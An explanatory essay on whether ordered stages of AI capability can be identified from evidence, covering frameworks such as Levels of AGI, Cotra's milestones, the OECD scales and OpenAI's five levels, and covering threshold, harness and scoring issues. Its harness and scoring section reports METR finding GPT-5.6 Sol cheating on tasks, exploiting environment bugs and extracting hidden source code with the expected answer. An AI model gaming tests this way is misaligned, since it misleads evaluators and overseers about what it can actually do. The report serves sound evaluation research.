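# Can Ordered Stages of AI Capability Be Identified from Evidence?

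## The stage models proposed for AI, and what fixes their order

Companies, forecasters and researchers often describe AI progress as a series of stages, such as chatbot, reasoner, agent and innovator. A *stage* is a period of development marked by a set of capabilities that go together, differ in kind from what came before and hold a fixed place in a sequence. A *level* is only a band between two cut points on a scale, and a *milestone* is a single achievement that can be dated. A *stage model* is a claim that development passes through named stages in a given order.

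An order of stages can be true by definition or be an empirical finding. If each later stage is defined to include the earlier one, no system can go through them in the wrong order, just as anyone who scores 90 in an exam has also scored at least 50. If the stages are separate abilities that appear one after another, the order is a finding, which the next system could overturn. Most children walk before they read, for example, but some children who cannot walk can read.

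The proposals for AI mix the two, sometimes within one scheme, and the order of their stages may be fixed in three ways. The stages may be nested thresholds, meaning cut points on one quantity, so that passing the higher entails having passed the lower. The order may rest on a claim that developers cannot build one skill until they have built another. Or the order may be stipulated, by expert judgement or by convention. No evidence can overturn an order of nested thresholds, so we learn nothing about how AI develops from the fact that the order holds.

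### Percentiles of skilled adults

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, is the clearest case of nested thresholds. It grades systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Its five levels above "No AI" measure *performance*, or how well a system does a task compared with people. An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled human. A Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th, and an Exceptional one (originally "Virtuoso") the 99th. A Superhuman one outperforms everyone. The percentiles cover only adults with the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

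*Levels of AGI* combines these performance levels with *generality*, which is either narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, counts as Superhuman Narrow AI. ChatGPT, as of September 2023, counted as Emerging AGI because it was Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at most other tasks.

A general rating depends on the minimum level a system reaches on most tasks, and this fixes the order of the ratings. For a fixed list of tasks, let f(p) be the share on which a system reaches at least the p-th percentile of skilled adults. This share cannot grow as p rises, so f(90) is never larger than f(50). If a general rating requires f(p) to be at least some share q, then a system that passes at the 90th percentile also passes at the 50th, whatever q is. Morris and colleagues decline to specify q, but they expect it to be very high, though probably below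 100%. The choice of q does affect which rating a system gets. Suppose a system reaches the 50th percentile on 95% of tasks, the 90th on 60% and the 99th on 20%. It is Competent if q is 90% and Expert if q is 50%.

The argument requires a fixed list of tasks and a fixed comparison group. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, so a system might lose a level only because the test changed, which would not be evidence about development. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for adjudicating claims about AGI, also argues that the mapping from percentiles to levels needs further specification and that no institution has a fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to treating generality,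 the second dimension, as binary. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they instead offer five grades of generality, based on the breadth of tasks that an agent masters; the fourth requires mastery of the majority of human cognitive task domains. This scale is finer but follows the same logic, since an agent that has mastered most domains has also mastered a few.

These levels are bands between percentile cut points, and nothing about the 90th percentile suggests a change in kind. Google DeepMind's later cognitive framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), nevertheless describes them as "a series of important stages". In the more careful 2023 paper, Morris and colleagues leave open the order in which systems acquire strong skills in particular areas. They treat that order as a safety question, because strong chemical engineering without strong ethical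 reasoning may be a dangerous combination. They also expect the pace between levels to be uneven, possibly accelerating once systems can learn new skills. The percentile levels do not address the order in which skills develop or the pace of progress.

The same paper does make a prediction about order, in its treatment of autonomy. Morris and colleagues define six levels of autonomy: no AI, AI as a tool, AI as a consultant, AI as a collaborator, AI as an expert that drives the work, and AI as a fully autonomous agent. Capability "unlocks" these levels but doesn't determine which one is used, because designers and users may prefer to give a capable system less autonomy. For each level of autonomy, the paper gives the capability level at which successful deployment becomes possible or likely. AI as a consultant is likely with Expert Narrow AI or with Emerging AGI (capability level 1), since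 a general system at level 1 may reach level 2 or 3 on some tasks. A fully autonomous agent is likely only with Exceptional AGI or above.

That prediction links how well a system performs to how much people leave to it. It would look wrong if people came to rely on fully autonomous assistants whose general performance was only Competent. But the definition of the top autonomy level weakens this test, because Morris and colleagues take it as implicit that an agent at that level acts in an aligned fashion without continuous human oversight and consults someone when necessary. A defender of the scheme could refuse to count any autonomous system that misbehaves, and enough such refusals would make the prediction true by definition.

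### What Cotra's milestones entail

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, proposes milestones in which the two kinds of order are clearly distinct. She asks what would happen to output in an economic sector if all the humans vanished from it, and what would happen if all the AIs did. *Adequacy* is the first time that removing the humans would not reduce output to zero, because the AIs could keep some production going by themselves. *Parity* is the first time that removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the humans would. *Supremacy* arrives when removing the humans would raise output, as it does in chess, where a human partner makes an AI play worse.

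Let H be the share of progress lost by removing humans, and A the share lost by removing AIs. Then:

- adequacy means H < 100%
- parity means A > H
- supremacy means H < 0

We assume that A lies between 0 and 100%, since removing the AIs does not speed up progress and cannot eliminate more than all of it. If a sector has reached supremacy, H is below zero and therefore below A, so the sector has also reached parity. If it has reached parity, H is below A, which is at most 100%, so H is below 100% and the sector has also reached adequacy. Because each milestone entails the one before it, their order cannot reverse, though two may fall on the same day if progress is abrupt enough.

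The order depends partly on the lower bound on A. Without that bound, a sector could have supremacy without parity if humans and AIs got in each other's way so badly that removing either group would help, for example with H at −5% and A at −10%. That would be odd, because anyone running such a sector could switch the AIs off, so the assumption seems safe enough.

Cotra points out that H and A need not add up to 100%, because humans and machines are complements. Farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machinery, and they would fall by 100% without people. Agriculture has therefore not reached even adequacy, although its machines matter enormously. The farming row below follows her example, and the other numbers are invented.

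| Situation | H | A | Milestones reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 100% | over 90% | none |
| AIs barely keep research going alone | 98% | 40% | adequacy |
| AIs matter more than people do | 60% | 80% | adequacy, parity |
| Each workforce can nearly replace the other | 20% | 10% | adequacy |
| People get in the way | −5% | 95% | adequacy, parity, supremacy |

The fourth row comes from an older milestone of Cotra's, "full automation of AI R&D". She had defined it as the point at which firing all the technical staff of the leading AI company would slow its technical progress by less than 25%, and she now describes it as somewhat beyond parity. The definitions don't guarantee that order. With H at 20% and A at 10%, a company would meet the 25% rule but lack parity, because its people could carry on almost as well without the AIs. Such a company may never exist, since AI systems good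 enough to push H down to 20% would probably contribute a great deal, making A large too. But that is an expectation that could be checked against evidence, whereas supremacy comes after adequacy by definition.

Cotra then applies the three thresholds to two sectors, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. By AI production she means everything from chips and fabs to fab equipment manufacturers and power plants. Her account puts research first. She would not be totally shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy, and expects it within a couple of years. Parity could take another couple of years, and supremacy perhaps one more. She thinks the resulting systems would learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need, including the skills for robots, mining and semiconductor manufacturing. Reaching the production milestones would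 then mainly require deploying AI and building enough actuators.

Six milestones can occur in 720 different orders if no two coincide. The definitions rule out 700 of these because each sector has to pass its own three milestones in sequence, which leaves 20 ways of interleaving the two sectors. Only the choice among those 20 is a forecast, so a forecaster should be judged on that choice alone. Putting all the research milestones before any production milestone is one of the 20. A looser version of her claim, in which each research milestone only has to precede the matching production milestone, fits five.

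H and A for research don't constrain H and A for production, so the claim "research before production" rests on her causal story about learning from little data. The claim would fail if, for example, a heavily automated supply chain could keep producing some chips and power with nobody present while AI research still depended more on people than on AIs. She also says that supremacy in AI production "entails" supremacy in practically any objectively measurable physical contest, because production demands an extremely diverse range of physical and scientific skills. This is plausible, but it also relies on a causal assumption, that skills transfer between tasks, whereas supremacy entails parity without any such assumption.

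### Many dimensions in one level

Cotra needs only two quantities per sector, but nesting takes more care when a level combines many abilities, because each level must include every requirement of the levels below it, at least as strictly. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to do this with explicit numbers. The scale is named after Kardashev's ranking of civilizations by the energy they can extract. Chojecki scores a system between 0 and 1 on ten axes, such as autonomy, planning and memory, and sets minimum scores that rise with the level. The minimum for planning is 0.5 at AAI-2, 0.7 at AAI-3 and 0.9 at AAI-4 ("Full AGI"). To pass AAI-2, a system must also have a positive self-improvement coefficient, the gain in overall capability per unit of resources used, for at least seven days in a row.

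The thresholds on the axes are properly nested, but the further conditions are less clearly so. AAI-2 requires "maintenance closure", meaning that a system must hold 80% of its baseline score for seven days, without human repairs, while interfaces and software libraries change around it. AAI-3 requires "expansion closure", meaning that the system finds and installs a new family of tools and measurably benefits. The AAI-3 gate does not repeat the maintenance requirement, so as written, a system that is good at acquiring tools but bad at keeping itself running could pass AAI-3 and fail AAI-2. The rating procedure includes a step that checks both closures, possibly to catch such cases. Either way, a scale defined by thresholds can still include a level whose position is an empirical guess.

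Chojecki also claims as a theorem that, under sufficient conditions, an AAI-3 agent that improves fast enough will eventually become AAI-5, his term for superintelligence. Even if the theorem is correct, it doesn't establish whether any actual agent meets those conditions.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) relied much more on judgement. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped to build nine five-level scales, which 25 reviewers went over in late 2024. Six of the scales concern thought and communication: language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, memory (with knowledge and learning), and critical thinking (with metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking). The other three concern vision, the handling of objects, and the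 intelligence of robots. Level 1 covers problems that AI has solved, and level 5 means simulating every aspect of the human ability. The OECD says it ordered the levels by increasing difficulty for AI systems. It also wants the levels to differ qualitatively, which makes them more like stages than DeepMind's percentiles are.

The experts used formal tests where they existed, but for many of the higher levels there were none, so they estimated. That is a reasonable way to make a scale for policymakers, but it means that informed people stipulated much of the order, and some of it looks optional. On the creativity scale, AI output that is valuable to users belongs to level 1, novel output to level 2 and surprising output to level 3. Yet output can be novel without being valuable, as when a program prints random strings. The language scale has six dimensions, including the number of languages,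 the modality (speech or text) and the ability to reason, and all six rise together in the level descriptions. A system that handles forty languages but reasons badly has no obvious place on that scale.

The OECD also infers from the ordering by difficulty that AI at a given level can do everything up to that level. This doesn't follow, because a system may be able to do a kind of task that is harder for AI in general and still be unable to do an easier kind. There are examples in the OECD's own ratings, which it finalized in November 2024 and so describe models now long out of date. On the problem-solving scale, it put large language models at level 3 for handling problems in natural language, but nearer to level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle. On the social scale, it gave level 2 to both ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO. ChatGPT 4o remembered conversations well but had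 no body and no sense of identity, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was worse at social problem solving.

The OECD answers that a rating describes the general state of the art, and that any specific system may lack some aspects of it. Symbolic planners can therefore meet level 2 while language models approach level 3. The order still holds, but only for AI systems as a whole, so it cannot be used to predict what the next model will be able to do.

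### OpenAI's levels and Manheim's objection

OpenAI has the best-known sequence, and the reason for its order is the hardest to determine. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its staff five levels. Executives and other senior leaders had developed the levels and considered them a work in progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* gives the wording of an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced. That wording is looser in places than the definitions in Bloomberg's article.

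| Level | As Bloomberg described it | In the document, via Axios |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | Converses with people in ordinary language | Conversational language |
| 2. Reasoners | Basic problem solving on a par with a person with a doctorate and no tools | Human-level problem solving |
| 3. Agents | Spends several days taking actions for a user | Can take actions |
| 4. Innovators | Comes up with new innovations | Can aid in invention |
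| 5. Organizations | Does the work of an organization | Does the work of an organization |

These levels describe different abilities rather than thresholds on one quantity. Taking actions is not a higher degree of problem solving, and inventing something is not just completing a longer task. The early reports gave no argument for the order. Both outlets compared it to the car industry's levels of self-driving, which Morris and colleagues also cite as a model for their own scheme. The comparison makes the order seem natural without giving a reason for it. The two AI scales also place agents differently. OpenAI puts them in the middle, whereas Morris and colleagues put the fully autonomous agent at the top of their autonomy scale and tie it to performance at the 99th percentile. The difference is partly one of definition, since an assistant that works for several days is not yet fully autonomous,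 but it shows that the word "agent" is too imprecise to identify a stage by itself.

Soon after OpenAI's levels became public, David Manheim, a researcher who writes on AI risk, objected that they are distinct applications or outcomes of AI, and that calling them levels implies a roadmap he doubted OpenAI had. He pointed out that many people act competently for themselves and others without being able to solve doctorate-level problems, and that many organizations run grocery stores, taxi companies or manufacturing plants without employing anyone with a doctorate. He argued that a future system might likewise be an agent without the reasoning (level 3 without 2), an innovator that could not work independently for several days (4 without 3), or an organization that never innovates (5 without 4). He also thought the upper levels read more like kinds of superintelligence than steps towards human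 ability. In Nick Bostrom's typology, which separates intellects that are faster, better in quality or collective, innovators would perhaps belong with quality and organizations with the collective kind, and neither kind is a higher degree of the other. Manheim suspected that the scheme served mainly as marketing.

This is a sound argument against logical dependence, because if people can have one without the other, the first does not contain the second.

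The best reply to Manheim is that the order may describe how hard each stage is to engineer, and human abilities are a poor guide to that. Developers might find agents harder to build than reasoners, even though people without doctorates run errands every day. Similarly, they built a chess program that could beat nearly everyone long before they had anything with general competence.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made remarks that fit this reading. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reports that he told an audience in September 2024, after the release of the reasoning model o1, that the exciting thing about level two is that it "enables level three relatively quickly". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is upgrading itself* reports the same chain with one more step, in which reasoning models allow agents and agents would then lead to systems that innovate.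 Altman made these remarks after the levels were already in place, and they include no reason why organizations, the top level, should have to wait for innovators. Manheim's grocery store example applies most strongly to that last step.

Altman also treated the scheme as approximate. According to a transcript of the video commentary *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'*, he listed the five levels at OpenAI's developer conference that autumn, added "roughly", and said that the right framework was one exponential. Someone who sees progress as a smooth curve can still mark levels along it, but only as milestones, without claiming that they differ in kind.

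"Engineering difficulty" can mean several things, each with different predictions. If reasoning is a component of agency, as "enables" suggests, then systems with weak reasoning should make weak agents, whoever builds them. If agents are merely harder to build, they should tend to come later, but a developer who put enough effort into them could have them early. If the list is OpenAI's order of work, a rival with other priorities could reverse it, and we would learn little about AI from the reversal. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, thought that the company might one day skip a level or two. That would count against the order only if the skipped ability were still missing afterwards, so a system that became an agent and an innovator on the same day would not contradict it.

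Defending the sequence by difficulty requires a measure of difficulty that does not depend on when each stage arrived, such as the performance of many systems on separate tests of reasoning and of agency. If the only evidence that agents are harder than reasoners is that agents came later, the order is again true by definition, and Manheim's three combinations could never count against it.

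## Choosing what to observe and when a capability counts as acquired

To test an order such as "reasoners before agents", we need to know when each ability appeared, and in which system. The order can hold or fail depending on whether "AI development" means one model during its training, a set of models of increasing size, one developer's successive releases, or the best score in the world on each date.

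### Four kinds of developmental data

Only a training run follows a single learner over time. Researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains, and test each copy. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) did this for four types of language model, recording the probability each one assigned to a given word at different points in training. Researchers can also repeat a training run, which they can't do with a child's development. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) measured how much results vary between runs using 576 separately trained models, which combined 8 random starting points with 12 amounts of text from several sources.

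Repeated training runs can show that a given model design, trained on given text, regularly acquires skill A before skill B. This doesn't establish that the order is universal, since the text may contain more examples of A. Developers also rarely publish checkpoints of their largest models, so most of this evidence comes from small models.

Comparing models of increasing size is like testing four-year-olds and ten-year-olds on the same afternoon. If the developer keeps the data and training method constant, the comparison shows roughly how large a model has to be before a capability appears. It doesn't show that the large model was ever in the small one's state, and the large model may have acquired the same skills in the opposite order during training. Models on public leaderboards differ in many ways besides size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns,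 2025) analysed a leaderboard with results for more than 4,500 models with 64 architectures.

A developer's successive releases show what customers could use and when. But a new release may differ from the last in its data, design, training and tools all at once, so a new ability may only mean that the developer decided to train for it. Kearns also warns of survivorship bias, because companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. Models with uneven abilities that would contradict a proposed order may therefore never be released. Old releases also become unavailable. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, revised its test tasks in January, it re-measured only 14 of 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

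The best score in the world by date is the right series for forecasting when *any* system will do something, but it doesn't track a single learner. Suppose one company's model sets the reasoning record in March, and another company's model, which reasons badly, sets the record for agents in June. The records show "reasoner, then agent", although no system took both steps and the June model violates that order. Records also never fall, so they can't show that newer systems have lost an ability.

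The order of the records partly reflects what developers chose to work on. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out that benchmarks help set the direction of research and that developers' new techniques come to suit the benchmarks they are trying to beat. A capability may therefore arrive early just because it has a popular benchmark. The records also have gaps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and names GPT-5.5 among those it had not yet measured.

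### How the threshold can reverse an order

Test scores usually rise gradually, so someone has to decide which score counts as having the capability. The numbers below are invented.

| Checkpoint | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 55% | 10% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% |
| 4 | 78% | 60% |
| 5 | 80% | 92% |
| 6 | 80% | 96% |

Skill A passes 50% at checkpoint 2, and skill B does at checkpoint 4. But A levels off at 80%, so only B passes 90%. A comes first under any cutoff up to 78%, and B under any cutoff above 80%. Someone who picks the cutoff after seeing this table can therefore get either order.

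Chang and Bergen used a relative cutoff, counting a word as learned when the model had gone halfway from chance to its own best performance on that word. They adapted the idea from studies of children, which date a word to the age at which 50% of children produce it, but applied the 50% to one model's improvement instead of a share of children. In the table, with chance at zero, the halfway points are 40% for A and 48% for B, and A comes first. A still comes first if we require 90% of the way, because A then needs only 72% while B needs about 86%. The drawback is that a skill that levels off at a score of 10% would count as acquired at 5%.

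*A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) considers another rule, which dates learning to the point where the learning curve stabilizes. Under this rule, a skill that stalls before the model has mastered it also counts as mastered.

Researchers on second-language learning have disagreed for decades about when a grammatical structure counts as acquired. Some require the learner to use it correctly in 60%, 80% or 90% of cases. Others look for its *emergence*, which may mean a single use or several varied ones. Pallotti (2007), in *An operational definition of the emergence criterion*, proposed an explicit version of the emergence rule and worked it out for two Italian structures. For AI, the choice should depend on the purpose. A few successes may matter if the capability is dangerous, whereas an employer may have no use for an agent that fails one time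 in five.

One remedy is to use many cutoffs. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) reports the acquisition point at a cutoff of 0.50 and also the average over ten cutoffs from 0.50 to 0.95. But an average can hide a reversal in the order, and skill A would have no average because it never reaches 85%. Reporting the order at every cutoff is safer. The acquisition point is also uncertain at any single cutoff. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 60%, which covers two-thirds of skill B's rise between checkpoints 3 and 4. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

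METR's *time horizon* also depends on a cutoff. It is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR fits a curve that predicts success from task length, then finds the length at which predicted success is 50% or 80%. In its estimates from late 2025, the two cutoffs ranked two models in opposite orders. At 50%, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. At 80%, Codex-Max was ahead, with 32 minutes to Opus's 27. Opus did relatively well on long tasks, which made its curve flatter. This reversal may be due to chance, since the intervals at 50% ran from 75 minutes to nearly 6 hours for Codex-Max and from under 2 hours to over 20 for Opus.

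### Harness and scoring rules

Even with a fixed threshold, the same model can pass or fail depending on the test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a system has to work out the rules and the goal itself, using few moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores from the same day for Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter, which uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories.

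ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort on each harness. If a stage began at 90%, Astra would have reached it at all six settings with the Provider Adapter, where its lowest score was 96.7%, but at none with the Standard harness. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the equipment its developer built for it. A claim that Astra has reached the stage is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

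OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much here. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long histories, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also suggest that memory matters.

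Mixing harnesses can also exaggerate a jump between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in the outlet's own coverage, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

Harnesses don't always make this much difference. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI optimized for their own models, and found no significant difference in time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's harness in 50.7% of random resamples of the data, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%.

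The scoring rule can matter more than the harness. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon is:

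- about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule
- 71 hours if METR discards the cheating attempts
- over 270 hours if cheating counts as success

If a stage began at 40 hours, a working week, Sol would fall short under the standard rule and pass under the other two. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The 95% interval for the middle figure runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. The right rule depends on how we define the capability. "Completes software tasks as the client intended" excludes cheating, but someone worried about what a system could get away with might want to count it.

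Changing the tasks also changes the estimates. METR's January revision enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. Although neither model had changed, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

### Whether the test measures the capability in its name

A test may also measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score gives evidence about the capability the test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with a definition of that capability, but nearly half of the definitions were contested.

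Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems that its makers presented as useful for probing reasoning. A model also needs reading comprehension and arithmetic to do well on it. Models score significantly lower on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions or close copies were in their training data. So a jump in GSM8K scores might mark when a model learned to reason, when it got better at reading, or when it was trained on the answers. A model could also suddenly seem to have acquired reasoning when it has only learned a strict answer format, which 21% of the benchmarks require.

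Kearns describes two checks psychologists use. Scores on two maths tests should rise and fall together across models (*convergent validity*), and they should track each other more closely than either tracks scores on, say, a history quiz (*discriminant validity*). A stage model needs both. If scores on one reasoning test predict scores on another no better than they predict scores on agency tests, the data don't justify treating reasoners and agents as separate stages.

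A capability's name can also be broader than the tasks used to measure it. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. An eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks therefore does not show that a model can do a day's work in other fields.

### Models are not independent cases

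Suppose 20 models all acquire A before B. If they were independent and either order were equally likely, the chance of this happening would be about one in a million. If all 20 are versions of two base models and inherited their order from them, the chance is one in four.

Real models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random guessing would give a third. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and, on a second leaderboard, between models with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after controlling for shared company and architecture, so more accurate models may be less independent of one another.

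*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If every pair among n cases has correlation r, their average carries as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent cases. Three models at 0.77 are therefore equivalent to 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2, independent cases.

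Shared ancestry may not be the whole explanation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models erred in the same direction on the same estimation questions, but that models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. Similar training text or quirks of the questions could produce this pattern. Because the paper compared errors, a study of stages would still have to measure how far related models acquire capabilities in the same order. Until someone does, it seems prudent to count families rather than individual models. Kearns describes a study that partly did this by removing redundant models from a leaderboard, which reduced the number from 3,862 to 591.

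### What to fix before looking at results

- The kind of development that the claim concerns: a training run, models of increasing size, one developer's releases, or the world's best scores.
- The test for each capability, and what else a system needs in order to pass it.
- The acquisition rule, and the range of thresholds over which the order has to hold.
- The harness, tools, reasoning effort and budget, and how to score cheating and missing runs.
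- Which models to include, and which of them to group as relatives.
- What would count as an order violation (a system that has a later capability but lacks an earlier one), and how many violations would sink the claim.

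## How to test whether capabilities arrive in a fixed order

A stage model implies that no system has a later capability without the earlier ones. Real systems rarely fit this pattern perfectly, so we need a way to distinguish a fixed order with a few exceptions from no order at all. The usual method comes from survey research. In the 1940s, the sociologist Louis Guttman looked for sets of questions in which anyone who says yes to a harder question also says yes to every easier one. On such a *Guttman scale*, you can tell which questions a person said yes to from the number of yeses alone. If AI capabilities form a Guttman scale, a system with three of four capabilities must have the first three.

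### Counting order violations

The table applies this idea to OpenAI's first four levels. The systems and results are invented. A 1 means the system has the capability.

| System | Chatbot | Reasoner | Agent | Innovator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

System 3 is an agent that reasons badly, and system 5 is an innovator that can't work as an agent. Manheim thought both combinations were possible.

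Guttman's *coefficient of reproducibility* is 1 minus the number of errors divided by the number of responses. The errors are the entries we would have to change to make every system fit the scale. Here we would have to change one entry for system 3 and one for system 5, so the coefficient is 1 − 2/20 = 0.90, which is just enough to accept the scale by Guttman's convention.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because with these column totals the coefficient could not have fallen below 0.70, however the entries were arranged. Predicting that every system is a chatbot and a reasoner but neither an agent nor an innovator fits the scale and gets only 6 of the 20 entries wrong.

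This floor is even higher when some tasks are very easy and others very hard. Suppose 100 systems attempt four tasks, and 98 pass the first, 95 the second, 5 the third and 2 the fourth. If we predict "pass, pass, fail, fail" for every system, we make 2 + 5 + 5 + 2 = 14 errors in 400 responses. The coefficient is therefore at least 0.965, even if results on the four tasks are unrelated.

The psychologist Jane Loevinger proposed a coefficient, H, that corrects for this. It equals 1 minus the observed number of order violations divided by the number we would expect if the capabilities were independent. For each pair of capabilities, the expected number is the number of systems multiplied by the share that lack the earlier capability and the share that have the later one. In the first table, two-fifths of the systems lack reasoning and two-fifths are agents, so we expect 5 × 2/5 × 2/5 = 0.8 agents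 without reasoning.

| Has the later, lacks the earlier | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoner, not chatbot | 0.6 | 0 |
| Agent, not chatbot | 0.4 | 0 |
| Innovator, not chatbot | 0.2 | 0 |
| Agent, not reasoner | 0.8 | 1 |
| Innovator, not reasoner | 0.4 | 0 |
| Innovator, not agent | 0.6 | 1 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2 |

H is therefore 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. A perfect scale has an H of 1, and unrelated capabilities have an H of about 0. Under a common rule of thumb from the political scientist Robert Mokken, an H below 0.3 is too low for a scale and an H above 0.5 indicates a strong one, so our five systems form a weak scale at best. In the example with 100 systems, unrelated tasks would produce about 4.3 violations, so H would be close to 0 even though the coefficient of reproducibility would stay above 0.96.

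Five systems are also too few to show much. If we shuffle the 1s at random within each column of the first table, we get two or fewer violations 31% of the time. Even a perfect scale turns up in about 5% of shuffles.

Researchers usually calculate H after sorting the tasks by how many people pass them. A test of a stage model should use the order that the model proposes, because sorting by pass rate picks a favourable order after the fact. If more systems turned out to be agents than reasoners, sorting would swap OpenAI's second and third levels and hide the evidence against their proposed order.

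A high H also doesn't show why an order holds. When systems differ greatly in overall strength, the strong ones pass nearly everything and the weak ones pass only the easiest tasks. H will then be high for almost any mixture of easy and hard tasks, whether or not the easy ones are needed for the hard ones.

### Order during training

Checkpoints saved during training can show the order in which a model acquired its capabilities, which the finished model can't. For *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model design, from different random starts on the same 181 megabytes of text. Every 100 training steps, they ran 96 probes of grammar and meaning. Each probe consists of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical, and the score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.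 On 64 of the probes, all 48 models finished above the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers recorded the training step at which each model reached 90% of its final accuracy on each skill, then ranked each model's skills from earliest to latest. The models acquired the skills in a broadly similar order. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.743, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. None of 1,000 repetitions with shuffled ranks produced an average that high.

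The researchers then compared the models with 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to 6 years, using speech samples from an earlier study. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions with words such as "what", and then relative clauses, as in "the boy that I saw". For each stage, the researchers picked a probe that tests subject-verb agreement in that kind of sentence. Forty-six of the 48 models acquired the three skills in the same order as the children.

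Evanson and colleagues calculate the probability that 46 models would match children's learning order by chance as (1/6)^46, which treats the models as independent. Since the models shared one design and one training text, the true probability could be close to one in six. The 46 matches show that the order is repeatable under these conditions, but they are much weaker evidence that models and children learn alike.

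The models finished learning the skills in a regular order, but they did not learn them one at a time. Across early, middle and late skills, scores on 95% of tests were already improving within the first 300 steps. This is parallel learning, in which capabilities improve together from the start but at different speeds. The regular order of finishing therefore does not support a stage model based on sequential learning, in which each stage begins only after the previous one is complete.

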